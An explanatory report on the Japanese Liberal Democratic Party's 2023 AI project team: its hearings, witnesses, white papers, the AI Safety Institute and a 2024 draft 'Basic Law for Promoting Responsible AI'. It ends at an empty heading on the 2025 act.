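# The Liberal Democratic Party's 2023 AI hearings in Japan, under Takuya Hirai and Masaaki Taira

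## The project team, its leaders and how its hearings worked

In February 2023 Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) set up a group of its own legislators to work out what the country should do about artificial intelligence. Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, chaired the group, which was called the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the project team). Takuya Hirai, a former digital minister, headed the larger party policy body it belonged to, the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters). By the end of the year the team had held 26 hearings, at which companies, researchers and officials briefed party legislators and took questions, and had sent the government a set of recommendations. The hearings were party meetings, not sessions of parliament, and had no legal force.

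### Japan's position when ChatGPT arrived

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a timeline of Japanese AI policy, Yutaka Matsuo's *生成AIの産業における可能性* (The Potential of Generative AI in Industry) places the founding of the project team directly after that release. Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, is not a detached observer, since he spoke at the team's second hearing and later chaired the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts. The dates support his timeline, though. The council first met on 11 May 2023, more than three months after the team did. The team was holding its fifth hearing when OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March.

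ChatGPT runs on a foundation model. In the LDP's 2023 white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー*, the team defined this as a machine-learning model that developers first train on a large body of general data and then fine-tune, so that it can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One such model can be used in many industries at once, which did not fit well with the way Japan had handled AI until then.

Since 2019 the government had relied on soft law (voluntary guidelines) rather than hard law (binding legislation), starting with a set of "human-centred" AI principles that year. It reasoned that the state should impose as few legal duties as possible on developers and users so as not to hold back innovation. No general AI law was under discussion, and each field's own laws covered AI in medicine, transport and other areas.

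By early 2023 the team thought the assumptions behind this policy were changing. It wrote in its 2023 white paper that the European Union and the United States had been working on binding rules for several years, and that most of the leading foundation models came from Western companies. It thought Japan's AI market might become isolated if the country's rules differed too much from European and American ones. The team also noted that the government had updated its national AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022, but for 2023 planned only a chapter in a broader innovation strategy, not a new edition. The trade publication DIGITIMES similarly attributed the team's creation to a fear within the LDP that the government was moving too slowly.

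A year later, in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (the 2024 white paper), the team still wanted Japanese policy to be based on soft law, such as guidelines, with a minimum of hard law for AI models that carry very large risks. Parliament passed an AI Act on 28 May 2025. According to the Prime Minister's Office's outline (AI法の概要), the act requires businesses to cooperate with the state's measures and provides for government investigations, guidance and advice.

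### How a party proposal reaches the government

The digital headquarters sits inside the LDP's Policy Research Council, which approves party policy. In 2023 the party's president, Fumio Kishida, was also prime minister, so an approved proposal could easily reach the head of government.

The headquarters and its predecessors had been sending the government proposals on digital policy for two decades, since 2010 in an annual series called Digital Nippon. The LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023) (Digital Nippon 2023) lists the Digital Agency as the party's main success. The headquarters, then a special committee, proposed the agency in June 2020, parliament passed the laws to create it in May 2021, and it opened that September. The party also took credit for a 2014 law on cybersecurity and a 2016 law on the use of data, which legislators had introduced themselves through a cross-party group. Three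 later bills from the group, drafted between 2018 and 2020, did not become law, but the party maintained that they paved the way for laws the government introduced afterwards. This is the LDP's own account of its influence, and the pandemic must also have played a part, because it had exposed how badly the state's computer systems worked together. Still, the record shows what members of a party project team could reasonably hope to achieve.

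The AI proposals went through the same process. The team had a draft of its white paper by 30 March 2023, one week after its seventh hearing. The file name of the summary version, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), marks it as final on 13 April. On 9 May the team delivered the paper to Kishida at the prime minister's office, together with a second paper, on web3, the party's term for blockchain-based internet services. *AI web3 White Paper*, a page of nishio's personal notes, includes a machine translation of the party's news item on the delivery and a post by Taira announcing that the Policy Research Council had approved both papers and that they were now LDP policy. They were not yet government policy, because ministries still had to adopt the recommendations and the party's approval did not oblige them to.

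The LDP still develops AI proposals for the government through its digital headquarters. In April 2026 Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years* cited a Kyodo News report that the headquarters would discuss a new LDP proposal for AI spending, intended for the government's next AI Basic Plan.

### Who did what

The project team was one of five that the digital headquarters ran in 2022 and 2023. The others dealt with disaster response, web3, digital skills and digital security. Digital Nippon lists fourteen officers for the AI team, with Taira as chair and Akihisa Shiozaki as executive director, the officer in charge of the team's secretariat. They held the same posts on the web3 team. Taira was also one of three acting heads of the digital headquarters, directly under Hirai, and Shiozaki was one of its deputy directors.

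Sources differ slightly on when the team began. The white paper gives the founding date as 3 February 2023, the day of the first hearing. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai's *Publishing of a working draft of a Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI* (2024) puts the launch in January. The officer list is dated 25 January, so the party probably appointed the officers in late January and the team first met on 3 February.

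Taira chaired the AI hearings. Hirai is not among the team's fourteen officers, and his documented connection to the team is that he headed the body to which it belonged. The party's news item on the meeting with Kishida mentions him only in that capacity. The published schedules of hearings do not record which legislators came, so Hirai may have attended many of them or none. Neither white paper attributes a question or a remark about the hearings to him, but this is weak evidence that he was absent, since the two papers contain almost nothing about what any individual legislator said.

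Hirai's headquarters held a separate series of hearings, which is easy to confuse with Taira's. Digital Nippon lists eleven dates between 15 February and 28 April 2023, most of them starting at around eight in the morning. The hearings mostly covered digital government infrastructure, such as shared cloud services, common software for municipalities and the maintenance of state computer systems. In the one session that overlapped with the AI team's field, on 27 April, Amazon Web Services presented its support for Japan's digital transformation, with AI among the topics. That session is missing from the project team's own schedule, and there is no record of whether Hirai chaired it.

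Shiozaki seems to have shared the job of explaining the team's work in public. According to nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, a machine-translated extract from the technology news site CNET Japan, Shiozaki presented the party's AI proposals at a conference in Tokyo in the summer of 2023.

A working group of outside experts assisted the legislators. The draft of the 2023 white paper lists its members as Takuya Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey & Company and four lawyers: Hiroyuki Sanbe, Jun Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Masaharu Koyano. Koyano also served as the group's secretariat. The project team acknowledged that the group helped greatly in sorting the issues and writing the paper. Sanbe (2023), in *AI White Paper*, a notice on the website of Atsumi & Sakai, described the paper as including recommendations made by the working group.

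This makes it harder to trace a recommendation back to a hearing, because a sentence in the white paper may come from a witness, a legislator or a lawyer who had held the view for years. Sanbe was both lawyer and witness, having spoken at the first hearing alongside officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency. Okada later joined the government's AI Strategy Council. In February 2024 volunteers from the group, whose membership had changed somewhat by then, brought the team their own draft of an AI law.

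### What happened at a hearing

Each session had one or more set topics, with one or more speakers on each. Some sessions had a single prominent guest. Others mixed outside speakers with civil servants. On 11 May 2023, for example, the translation company DeepL spoke about its technology, the communications ministry reported on a meeting of G7 ministers, and the Cabinet Office explained the AI Strategy Council, which had first met that day. A few sessions consisted only of ministry briefings. The hearings were therefore partly a way for the ruling party to keep track of its own government.

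Legislators questioned experts at the team's meetings. The 2023 white paper includes three quotations from experts whom the team had asked about the impact of large language models. Footnotes give the speaker, session number and date for each, so someone evidently took notes or recorded the sessions. The paper does not include the questions or name the legislators who asked them. In the 2024 white paper, the team described its meetings over the following year as frank exchanges of views with more than 80 experts, which suggests discussion as well as presentations but does not show who asked what.

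The LDP wrote in Digital Nippon that since the pandemic it had often met online as well as in person, which let it talk to leading figures around the world. The two AI schedules do not show which sessions were held online, how long they lasted, or whether reporters could attend all or part of them. Neither schedule includes slides or mentions where the party published any.

The team did not keep its March draft secret, although the cover is stamped 厳秘 ("strictly confidential"). Taira's website hosts the file, and Sanbe's notice, dated the same day as the draft, linked to the full text.

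### The two schedules and their limits

The main record of the hearings consists of two tables, one annexed to each white paper. The table in the 2023 white paper covers seven sessions from 3 February to 23 March 2023. The table in the 2024 white paper covers 33 sessions from 10 April 2023 to 21 March 2024. Of these, 19 took place in 2023, the last on 7 December. Both tables list only the date, topic and speaker. The pace was uneven, with no sessions in August 2023 and seven in the thirty days from 8 November to 7 December.

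The tables differ in how precisely they identify speakers, as the following count for 2023 shows.

| | 3 February to 23 March | 10 April to 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 7 | 19 |
| Speaker entries | 14 | 49 |
| Entries that name a person | 9 | 5 |
| Entries that name only an organisation | 5 | 44 |

For most of the year, we know that Meta or the economy ministry briefed the team, but not whether the speaker was a senior executive, a lobbyist or an engineer. A topic such as "initiatives on large language models at private companies" gives little idea of what the company asked for, if anything.

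The tables are incomplete in other ways too. In the 2023 white paper, the team referred to experts it had consulted both inside and outside its meetings, but the schedule covers only the meetings. It also shows no session at which members debated the draft. The record of the sister team on disaster response, reproduced in Digital Nippon, ends with one meeting on an outline and another at which members approved the proposal and left the final wording to the chair. The AI team presumably did something similar between 23 March and mid-April, but its annex stops at the last hearing. The draft annex also gives the wrong weekday for 17 March and misprints the given name of one of the witnesses, Kazuto Ataka.

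Web searches have turned up no minutes, slides or session-by-session reports for the 2023 hearings. Some may well exist in Japanese newspapers or on the websites of individual members and speakers. The party still quotes selectively from its hearings. For example, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) includes, near its opening, a remark that the AI researcher Shane Legg made to legislators.

The government's AI Strategy Council kept a fuller public record than the project team from the start. It published a summary of its first meeting, which lasted forty minutes, giving the time and place, the eight outside experts and the ministers or deputies present, the agenda, the papers and the main opinions (AI戦略会議, 2023). Three quoted sentences and their footnotes are the closest equivalent for the project team's 26 hearings of 2023.

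## The seven hearings of February and March 2023 and the white paper they produced

The project team held its first seven hearings in just under seven weeks. The final text of the 2023 white paper, which the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023) reprints as an appendix, lists these sessions:

| Date | Topic | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
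| 17 February | Japan's strategy in the new era of AI | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
| 22 February | Regulation in the new era of AI | AI contract-review association; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | AI's progress and problems; AI risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
| 14 March | Data and computing resources | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
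| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koichi Hashida, University of Tokyo |
| 23 March | World trends in the new era of AI | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

Five of the fourteen entries came from companies and corporate laboratories, four from universities and three from government bodies. The other two were Sanbe and a trade association for contract-review software. No trade union, consumer group or rights-holder group spoke. Several of the companies had a stake in what the team would recommend. Preferred Networks develops AI in Japan, Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, Stability AI is behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Robust Intelligence sold tools for testing AI systems.

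The white paper quotes three of the speakers. Matsuo thought the new models would probably affect almost all existing white-collar work. Ataka described an age in which people work machines to the limit and content appears without end. Kitano said that something comparable to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet was happening at explosive speed. The LDP's summary slides of 13 April open with these three quotations, before any recommendation.

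The English translation of the white paper mistakenly attributes these remarks to members of the project team. The Japanese text attributes them to 識者ら ("experts").

The footnotes to these three quotations are the only documented links between a particular speaker and a particular sentence in the paper. The quotations are about how large the change would be and contain no recommendations. A fourth quotation, which has no footnote, follows the team's complaint that Japan had come 29th of 63 countries in a digital competitiveness ranking. In it, unnamed "experts" worry that the country is not investing in proportion to its national strength. It is unclear whether they said this at a hearing.

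### Matsuo's three strategies

The second hearing is the only one where a speaker's advice can be compared with the white paper in detail, because Matsuo's slides are online. The slides, titled "The Evolution of AI and Japan's Strategy" and dated 17 February 2023, do not name the occasion, but their date and subject fit the hearing, and one slide contains the white-collar sentence almost word for word. The team may therefore have copied that quotation from the slide rather than from notes or a recording.

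Most of the talk introduced the field to people who had not followed it. Matsuo explained that a language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text, and that its performance keeps rising as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). He called this scaling law extremely important. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and cost between several hundred million and several billion yen to train. By April 2022 Google had a model with 540 billion. Matsuo described the competition as purely a war of scale.

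He then explained how OpenAI had turned such a model into ChatGPT. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers. Finally, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to earn high scores. Matsuo thought this training made the chatbot safe enough for huge numbers of people to use without scandal, and that they kept finding new uses, which surprised even researchers. He expected web search to shrink or disappear, office software to change completely, and developers to build specialised versions for law, accounting and medicine. He thought people would probably notice the effects on their own work within two or three years.

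The last slide before the end is on what Japan should do. Matsuo wrote that the die was cast and that Japan had a chance of winning, though it would be a hard fight and the country had to hurry. He listed three strategies:

1. Develop a large language model in Japan. Tens of billions of yen would be enough to make something similar to the existing ones, although the leaders would have moved further ahead in the meantime. Given how much was at stake, he considered this a cheap ticket into the contest, but thought the opportunity would not last long.
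2. Encourage companies to build services on models such as ChatGPT through their APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another. This would produce specialised Japanese applications for the domestic market, and he regarded it as the minimum. The drawback was that Japanese firms would have to keep paying fees, as they do to Apple for its app store.
3. Promote use. Japanese organisations had been slow to digitise, and software that takes instructions in ordinary language might let them skip a stage, as African countries had adopted mobile phones without first installing landlines.

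The team took up all three strategies but changed their order and emphasis. Foreign models come first in the white paper. The team wanted Japanese firms and researchers to learn quickly by speeding up applied work on top of the leading foreign models, or in partnership with the companies that made them. "In parallel" (並行して), the country should keep investing in its basic ability to develop foundation models, partly to train young researchers. The team's stated reason for this order was that many of the experts it had consulted, inside and outside its meetings, agreed that developing a competitive model with domestic resources alone would not be easy in the short term.

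The team was not rejecting Matsuo's advice. He had also warned that the leaders would keep advancing, and numbering a Japanese model first does not mean that he ranked it first. But the white paper lacks much of his urgency. It gives no sum of money for a Japanese model and does not mention a closing window. It calls for the ability to build one but does not propose a particular model. It also omits his warning about permanent fees, which was his main reservation about relying on foreign companies. The team was more ambitious than Matsuo about applications, which it hoped Japan would export. He had in mind mainly local products for a local market.

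The team expanded the third strategy into two of the paper's five chapters, one on use by government and one on use by business. It did not adopt the leapfrog argument, at least for small companies. It described moving their IT systems to the cloud as a precondition for benefiting from AI, so they would still have to go through the stage that Matsuo hoped they could skip.

The paper also contains smaller, uncredited traces of the talk. The team wrote that people were "discovering" new uses of AI one after another, which is close to the wording on one of Matsuo's slides. The paper's examples, such as correcting and summarising text, suggesting ideas and writing scientific papers, are also on his slides. The similar wording makes it likely that the drafters had the slides in front of them, although anyone writing about ChatGPT that spring might have chosen the same examples.

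On 29 March, the day before the date on the team's draft, Matsuo (2023) also submitted a one-page paper with the same three options and the same price to the government's own council on economic policy, the Council of New Form of Capitalism Realization. He had belonged to that council since 2021 and had told it about large language models in March 2022, almost a year before the project team existed. If officials later acted on one of his options, it would be hard to tell whether they got it from the party or directly from him.

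### Which recommendations match the other sessions?

Every match below is an inference, and some are much stronger than others.

The first hearing probably influenced the first recommendation, which was for a new national AI strategy. The team wrote that the government planned no separate strategy for 2023, using a Japanese phrase that marks the information as heard from others (とのことである). The Cabinet Office, which was responsible for the chapter that would take the strategy's place, had briefed the team on AI policy on 3 February. The team also asked the government to name a single body to direct AI policy, but the schedule does not show who suggested this.

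The hearings and the white paper match most closely on computing power. On 14 March Kitano and Nishikawa spoke about data and computing resources, and the white paper has a section on each. The team wrote that a model's performance improves dramatically once training reaches 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations. A single training run could take months, and developers had to repeat such runs many times, which few Japanese companies or universities could afford. The team recommended that the state expand the country's computing facilities and create a way for public and private users to share them. It based this proposal on a cloud service for AI research at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a state laboratory. The team also asked for more support for the semiconductor industry, especially for designing high-performance chips.

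It is not clear whether Kitano or Nishikawa proposed any of this. Kitano's footnoted remark comes from the same session but is not about computing policy. The government was also already moving in this direction. In a written statement to the AI Strategy Council on 11 May, the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, promised to expand the same facility with money from the previous fiscal year's supplementary budget, and that fiscal year had ended before the party approved the white paper.

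The recommendations on data may draw on two sessions. The team wanted public bodies to archive their data in a form that foundation models could use, and the government to lead the creation of a collection of Japanese text. It also wanted more Japanese material in the training data of both domestic and foreign models, noting as evidence that foreign image generators struggled to produce convincing pictures of Japan. The summary slides include an AI-generated image of Japanese shrines. Ren Ito, whose company made one of the best-known image generators, spoke a week before the date of the draft. The session on 14 March is an equally plausible source. After the hearings ended, the wording changed from "language bias" and a need for Japanese-language data in the LDP's March draft to "data bias" and "Japan-related data" in the final text, which would include pictures.

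The recommendations on government use match the hearings only weakly. The team called for several pilot projects to begin immediately, such as drafting ministers' answers to questions in parliament, helping to write legislation, taking minutes, analysing statistics and checking application forms for errors. It also wanted guidelines, a hackathon to find further projects, and a support team inside the government. The Digital Agency spoke twice and Microsoft Japan once, and either could have suggested such uses. However, government use of AI was not the listed topic of either agency session, and the paper's annex of examples from the United States, Estonia, Denmark and Spain looks more like desk research than testimony.

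The hearing on 22 February corresponds more closely to the recommendations on easing existing rules. Japan has a procedure by which a company can ask whether a planned business would be legal, and a "regulatory sandbox" in which it can test a new service under controlled conditions. The team wanted both to be faster and easier to use, because new AI businesses often ran into vested interests and political friction. One witness, a trade association whose members' software does work that lawyers would otherwise do, had an obvious reason to complain about such obstacles. The Digital Agency, which appeared at the same session, was already removing about 10,000 legal provisions that require things like paper documents or visual inspection. The white paper supported that programme too, so this recommendation may simply endorse what a government witness was already doing.

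On binding law, there are two candidates. Sanbe spoke about AI policy in Japan and abroad on 3 February, and Oshiba about risk and governance a month later. The team sorted the risks that foreign legislators were dealing with into three groups:

- Harm to human rights, health or safety, for example through surveillance or the exploitation of children and disabled people.
- Threats to national security, such as cyberattacks, military uses and leaks of data or technology.
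- Interference in democracy, including deepfakes of politicians and floods of AI-written comments on bills.

The white paper then recommended that the government study foreign rules and consider concretely which areas needed measures, "including legal regulation". This moved the team some way from the existing policy of relying on voluntary guidelines, though it fell well short of proposing an AI law. The white paper argued that the risks of choosing a completely different framework from Europe's and America's would eventually outweigh the benefits. Sanbe is the likelier source, but he also sat on the working group, so his influence did not depend on his testimony.

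Matsuo's slides also overlap with the white paper on schools. He reported that public schools in New York and Seattle had banned ChatGPT for homework, while other educators wanted to teach with it. The team weighed foreign bans against the benefits for learning, then asked for AI literacy in the public school curriculum and for guidance soon on whether pupils could use language models. The overlap is in content as well as topic, although the bans were widely reported at the time.

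Other recommendations don't match any one session. One would have let cities use special economic zones for AI projects in only one or two fields, instead of the five or so expected under the existing scheme. Another encouraged larger companies and public bodies to appoint a chief digital officer. The paper also briefly suggests guidelines on copyright and other intellectual property, although no rights-holder group had spoken at the hearings.

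### From the party to the government

The 30 March draft and the final paper are nearly identical, so the team had settled almost everything within a week of Ren Ito's appearance. The team delivered the paper to Kishida on 9 May, and the headline of the party's news item, which nishio reproduced, was about the request for a national strategy for the new era.

A week later, on 16 May, Hirai's digital headquarters published Digital Nippon 2023. It attached the full white paper and summarized it in about a page of the main text. The summary put foreign models first and domestic capacity second, as the white paper had. It also kept shared computing, archiving public data, drafting parliamentary answers and the possible need for law in the three risk areas. It left out the faster sandboxes, the special zones for cities and the single body to direct AI policy.

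The LDP also added points of its own. The headquarters asked the Digital Agency to run technical tests on data held by government bodies and work out which data to prepare for AI, which made the agency responsible for that recommendation. It warned about AI's electricity consumption, on which the team had made no recommendation. It also said the government should look for clever ways to use new technologies instead of regulating them uniformly. That is compatible with laws for a few serious risks, but the main text suggests a more relaxed view of regulation than the team's paper does.

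The AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May, two days after Kishida received the white paper. That is too soon for the delivery to have prompted the council's creation, though the draft had been public since the end of March. Three of the council's eight outside members had worked with the project team: Matsuo, who became chair; Kitano; and Jun Okada, a lawyer from the working group. The council's first paper on the main AI issues, dated 26 May, lists the same eight people.

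Several remarks at that first meeting resemble the white paper. The AI Strategy Council's published summary does not name the speakers, but the remarks seem to follow the order of the membership list, so the speakers can be guessed. One member, who was attending a conference in San Francisco, compared AI with the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The remark's place in the order and the comparison itself both suggest that this was Kitano. Another member, probably Okada, argued that sensible rules on serious risks to human rights, security and democracy could help businesses by making the law more predictable. The white paper lists the same three risk areas in the same order.

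A third remark matches the party's position. The speaker thought Japan could develop good services on foreign APIs in the short term but had to build its own high-quality Japanese model in the long term, with at least as many parameters as GPT-3. Judging by the order of the list, the speaker was probably Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo who had not spoken at any of the seven hearings. If so, the idea of starting with foreign models while building domestic capacity was common among Japanese experts that spring, and the government could have heard it without reading the party's paper.

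In its 2024 white paper, the LDP called the 2023 paper the beginning of everything and the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan. It reported in a slide overview that most of the recommendations had been carried out or were under way. The team also wrote that it had recognised the impact of generative AI from late autumn 2022, when ChatGPT first attracted attention, but it did not hold its first meeting until February 2023.

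## The hearings from May to December 2023 and the proposals that followed

The project team held 18 more hearings between 11 May and 7 December 2023. The schedule in the LDP's 2024 white paper has 48 speaker entries for these hearings. Of these, 24 are public bodies, mostly ministries reporting on their own work, and most of the rest are companies. Only four entries name a person: Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies online misinformation at the International University of Japan; Joichi Ito; Yutaka Matsuo; and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia.

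The schedule lists OpenAI only once in 2023, for the 10 April session with its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company next appeared on 8 February 2024, when it shared a session on new products with Amazon Web Services. The schedule does not name OpenAI's speaker for that session.

The white paper does not record what Google, Microsoft, Meta or Nvidia said at the 2023 sessions, or what legislators asked them. Web searches found no reports of the Google, Meta or Nvidia sessions. The remaining evidence is the topics, the choice of witnesses and the proposals that followed.

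### What the team wanted to know

Several of the team's hearings dealt with regulation. On 25 May it heard from BSA, an American trade group for software companies, on how Japan should regulate AI. On 27 September two private think tanks, Nomura Research Institute and one belonging to the electronics company NEC, explained other countries' rules. The Cabinet Office briefed the team on the US president's executive order on AI on 8 November, nine days after its signing, and officials presented British guidelines on secure AI development three weeks later. The team followed foreign law closely, but it learned about it from Japanese analysts and officials, and no foreign regulator spoke at the hearings.

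Two companies presented their approaches to risk. Robust Intelligence, which had also appeared in March, spoke on 18 July about third-party certification, in which an outside body checks an AI system. It sold testing tools, so it stood to gain if certification became common. Google Japan was the only witness on 10 October and presented its work on "responsible AI", the industry's usual term for a company's internal safety rules and checks. Huang was the only other witness after April to have a session alone.

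The 7 June hearing on disinformation brought together Yamaguchi, Adobe and the digital identity company xID. On 27 July the economy ministry, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Japan discussed the difficulty of securing enough computing power, which both companies rent out.

Meta, NEC and the Tokyo AI company ABEJA spoke about building models on 7 September, followed by SoftBank and the telecoms group NTT on 17 November. All but Meta are Japanese. In its April white paper the team had put foreign models first, but these invitations suggest that by the autumn it was taking domestic ones at least as seriously. The economy ministry also explained its support for model developers at the November session.

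Some sessions look like follow-ups to the team's own recommendations. The team had asked public bodies to archive their data for AI developers, and on 9 June it heard from the privacy regulator, the National Diet Library and the National Archives. It had also asked the government to start using AI itself, and in November four ministries and agencies described how they were doing so. Yokosuka and Osaka also spoke about using generative AI in local government.

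On 28 November Ito and Matsuo, who had both testified before the first white paper came out, returned to discuss Japan's 勝ち筋, or "path to winning", in the world. The team used the same word in the 2024 white paper, in the main text and in an annex on AI models. It wrote that each company should find its own path with the government's help, and that Japan could find one more easily in fields such as manufacturing and medicine, where it has good image, sound and other data. The word is common in Japanese business writing, so its use is only weak evidence that the hearing influenced the white paper.

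### Huang's week in Tokyo

More is known about the background to Huang's hearing on 4 December than about that of any other corporate session, because he met ministers and reporters on the same trip. According to a report on the news platform Nordot, Huang met Prime Minister Kishida that day and said afterwards that Kishida had asked for as many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models) as Nvidia could supply. He also said Nvidia would work on generative AI with SoftBank, NTT and the cloud company Sakura Internet. SoftBank and NTT had appeared before the project team on 17 November.

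The economy minister also met Huang. At a press conference on 5 December, published by the economy ministry (METI, 2023), he said he had told Huang about plans to spend 190 billion yen from the supplementary budget on the state's AI computing facility, models and other computing resources. He suggested closer cooperation between Nvidia and the national laboratory that runs the facility, and Huang was willing to work out the details. Lim (2023) reported in *Nvidia is promising to help Japan get the AI chips it needs* that on the same day Huang promised to help Japan obtain chips for a network of new data centres.

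The hearing's listed topic was Nvidia's AI strategy, so Huang probably discussed some of the same subjects with the legislators. It is unknown whether they pressed him on supply, prices or dependence on a single company. The Japan Times (2025) quoted him urging Japan to build its own AI infrastructure when he met the party's digital committee in April 2025: "You must build it yourself because it's your intelligence".

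### Which hearings fed the 2024 white paper?

The team held another 14 sessions between 26 January and 21 March 2024 and finished the white paper three weeks after the last one. It therefore heard a second set of witnesses on most subjects just before or during the writing.

| Subject | Witnesses, May to December 2023 | Witnesses, January to March 2024 | Recommendations, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
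| Disinformation | Yamaguchi; xID; Adobe | Fujitsu's laboratory; Isao Echizen, National Institute of Informatics | Tools to identify AI-made content; faster removal of illegal posts; fact-checking and public education |
| Certification | Robust Intelligence | AI Governance Association | A study of third-party audits |
| Computing power | Economy ministry; Amazon Web Services; Microsoft Japan | A national laboratory; Sakura Internet; the research institute Riken | Larger state facilities; financial support for data centres |
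| Models | Meta; NEC; ABEJA; SoftBank; NTT | Google Cloud Japan; IBM Japan; Preferred Elements; three academic researchers | State support for models built by Japanese companies and universities together |
| Foreign rules | Two think tanks; Cabinet Office | Naoto Ikegai, Hitotsubashi University; Cabinet Office; foreign ministry | Minimum binding rules for models with very large risks |

The two periods are hard to separate, as the recommendation on audits shows. Kojin Oshiba spoke for Robust Intelligence in March 2023, the company returned in July, and Oshiba came back in February 2024 as one of three speakers for the AI Governance Association. If he or his company persuaded the team, the schedule doesn't show when.

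On computing power, the team asked that public research bodies be able to pay for cloud services across several budget years without a gap. A cloud provider would welcome that, and Amazon or Microsoft could have raised it in July. But the team also wrote that Japan should not depend too heavily on foreign countries to run its computing infrastructure, and noted that a few companies dominated the cloud market, so if the two American companies argued for a larger role, they only partly succeeded.

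Adobe may have influenced the passage on disinformation, where the team mentioned technology that shows who made a piece of content and where it came from. Adobe had been promoting such technology for several years. The advice on elections must date from after the hearings, since the team wanted companies in Japan to copy a pact that 20 global companies signed in Munich in February 2024.

The most serious risk in the paper, loss of human control over AI, also fits the 2024 hearings better than the 2023 ones. The team noted that experts around the world were already warning that humans might lose control of a future artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as a person at most tasks), with destructive results. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who has often given this warning, spoke to the team about government policy for advanced AI on 7 March 2024. None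 of the topics listed for 2023 was about loss of control, although Google or Robust Intelligence could have mentioned it.

### The emergency proposal and the AI Safety Institute

In December 2023 the team issued an emergency proposal on AI. The schedule for 7 December lists the submission of an LDP proposal, which may well be this one. According to the 2024 white paper, the government then set up Japan's AI Safety Institute "in line with" the emergency proposal (これに沿って). The institute opened in February 2024 and was the third of its kind, after the British and American ones, and the first in Asia. Its job is to develop ways to evaluate the safety of AI systems.

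No hearing had a safety institute as its listed topic until 26 January 2024, when the Cabinet Office briefed the team on the institute the government was about to open. The idea more likely came from the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, around which time the British and American governments both announced institutes. Japanese officials could see those announcements too, so the proposal may have hastened a decision the government was already close to making, although the party claims that the government followed its lead.

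The team's influence is easier to see in what it wanted the institute to become. In April 2024 it praised the speed of the launch but wrote that the institute still needed people, money and, in effect, a life of its own (生命を吹き込み, "breathe life into"). It listed these tasks:

- Develop standards and tools for safety evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
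- Gather specialists in national security, cybersecurity and AI.
- Produce training materials for organisations that use AI.
- Study third-party audits that would be consistent with those abroad.

### The draft law of February 2024

On 16 February 2024, five members of the working group presented the team with an outline for a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". They were the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Ikegai, a law professor who had briefed the team on European and American law two weeks earlier.

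The working-group members argued in their draft that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules for the most powerful models while Japan relied on guidelines. They described two ways this could go wrong. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on common AI principles, offers its model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data, security or design. In the other, an American or European model causes an emergency, and its developer deals first with the regulators that have legal powers over it, so the Japanese government gets less information and has to wait longer for it.

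The authors' remedy was for the state to designate developers of foundation models above a certain size and with certain purposes. Each designated developer would have to:

- test its systems for high-risk uses, both internally and with outsiders;
- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training;
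- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- tell people when content comes from generative AI;
- publish what its models can and cannot do;
- support research on AI's risks to society.

Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute. The state would publish its assessments and could demand corrections, inspect premises and impose fines or criminal penalties. The law would set out the duties only in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. The proposal called this co-regulation and cited a Japanese law on digital platforms that already worked similarly.

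The draft's seven duties came from eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government in 2023. It left out a commitment to use AI against society's greatest challenges. Seven of those companies had appeared before the team between May and December: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce. The draft would have made most of those commitments legally binding on any of these companies that Japan designated. There is no evidence that anyone discussed the commitments at Google's session on responsible AI, though it would have been a natural place to do so.

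The September and November briefings on foreign rules covered some of the same topics as the draft, but they were probably not its source. The specialists who wrote it did not need the briefings. Two of the draft's main examples also came after the 2023 hearings. EU negotiators agreed on the main points of their AI law just after the last session in December, and the US Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule on 29 January 2024.

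The authors left open how to measure a model's size, whether developers should have to come forward themselves, how large the fines should be, and whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

The team attached the outline to the 2024 white paper and adopted the outline's principle, recommending "minimum necessary" legislation for models with extremely large risks. But it asked the government to work out which models and duties the law should cover, so the party did not commit to the seven duties or to criminal penalties. The team also wanted a review of existing laws in medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles, where a malfunction could do great damage.

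### The 2025 act and "AI White Paper 2.0"

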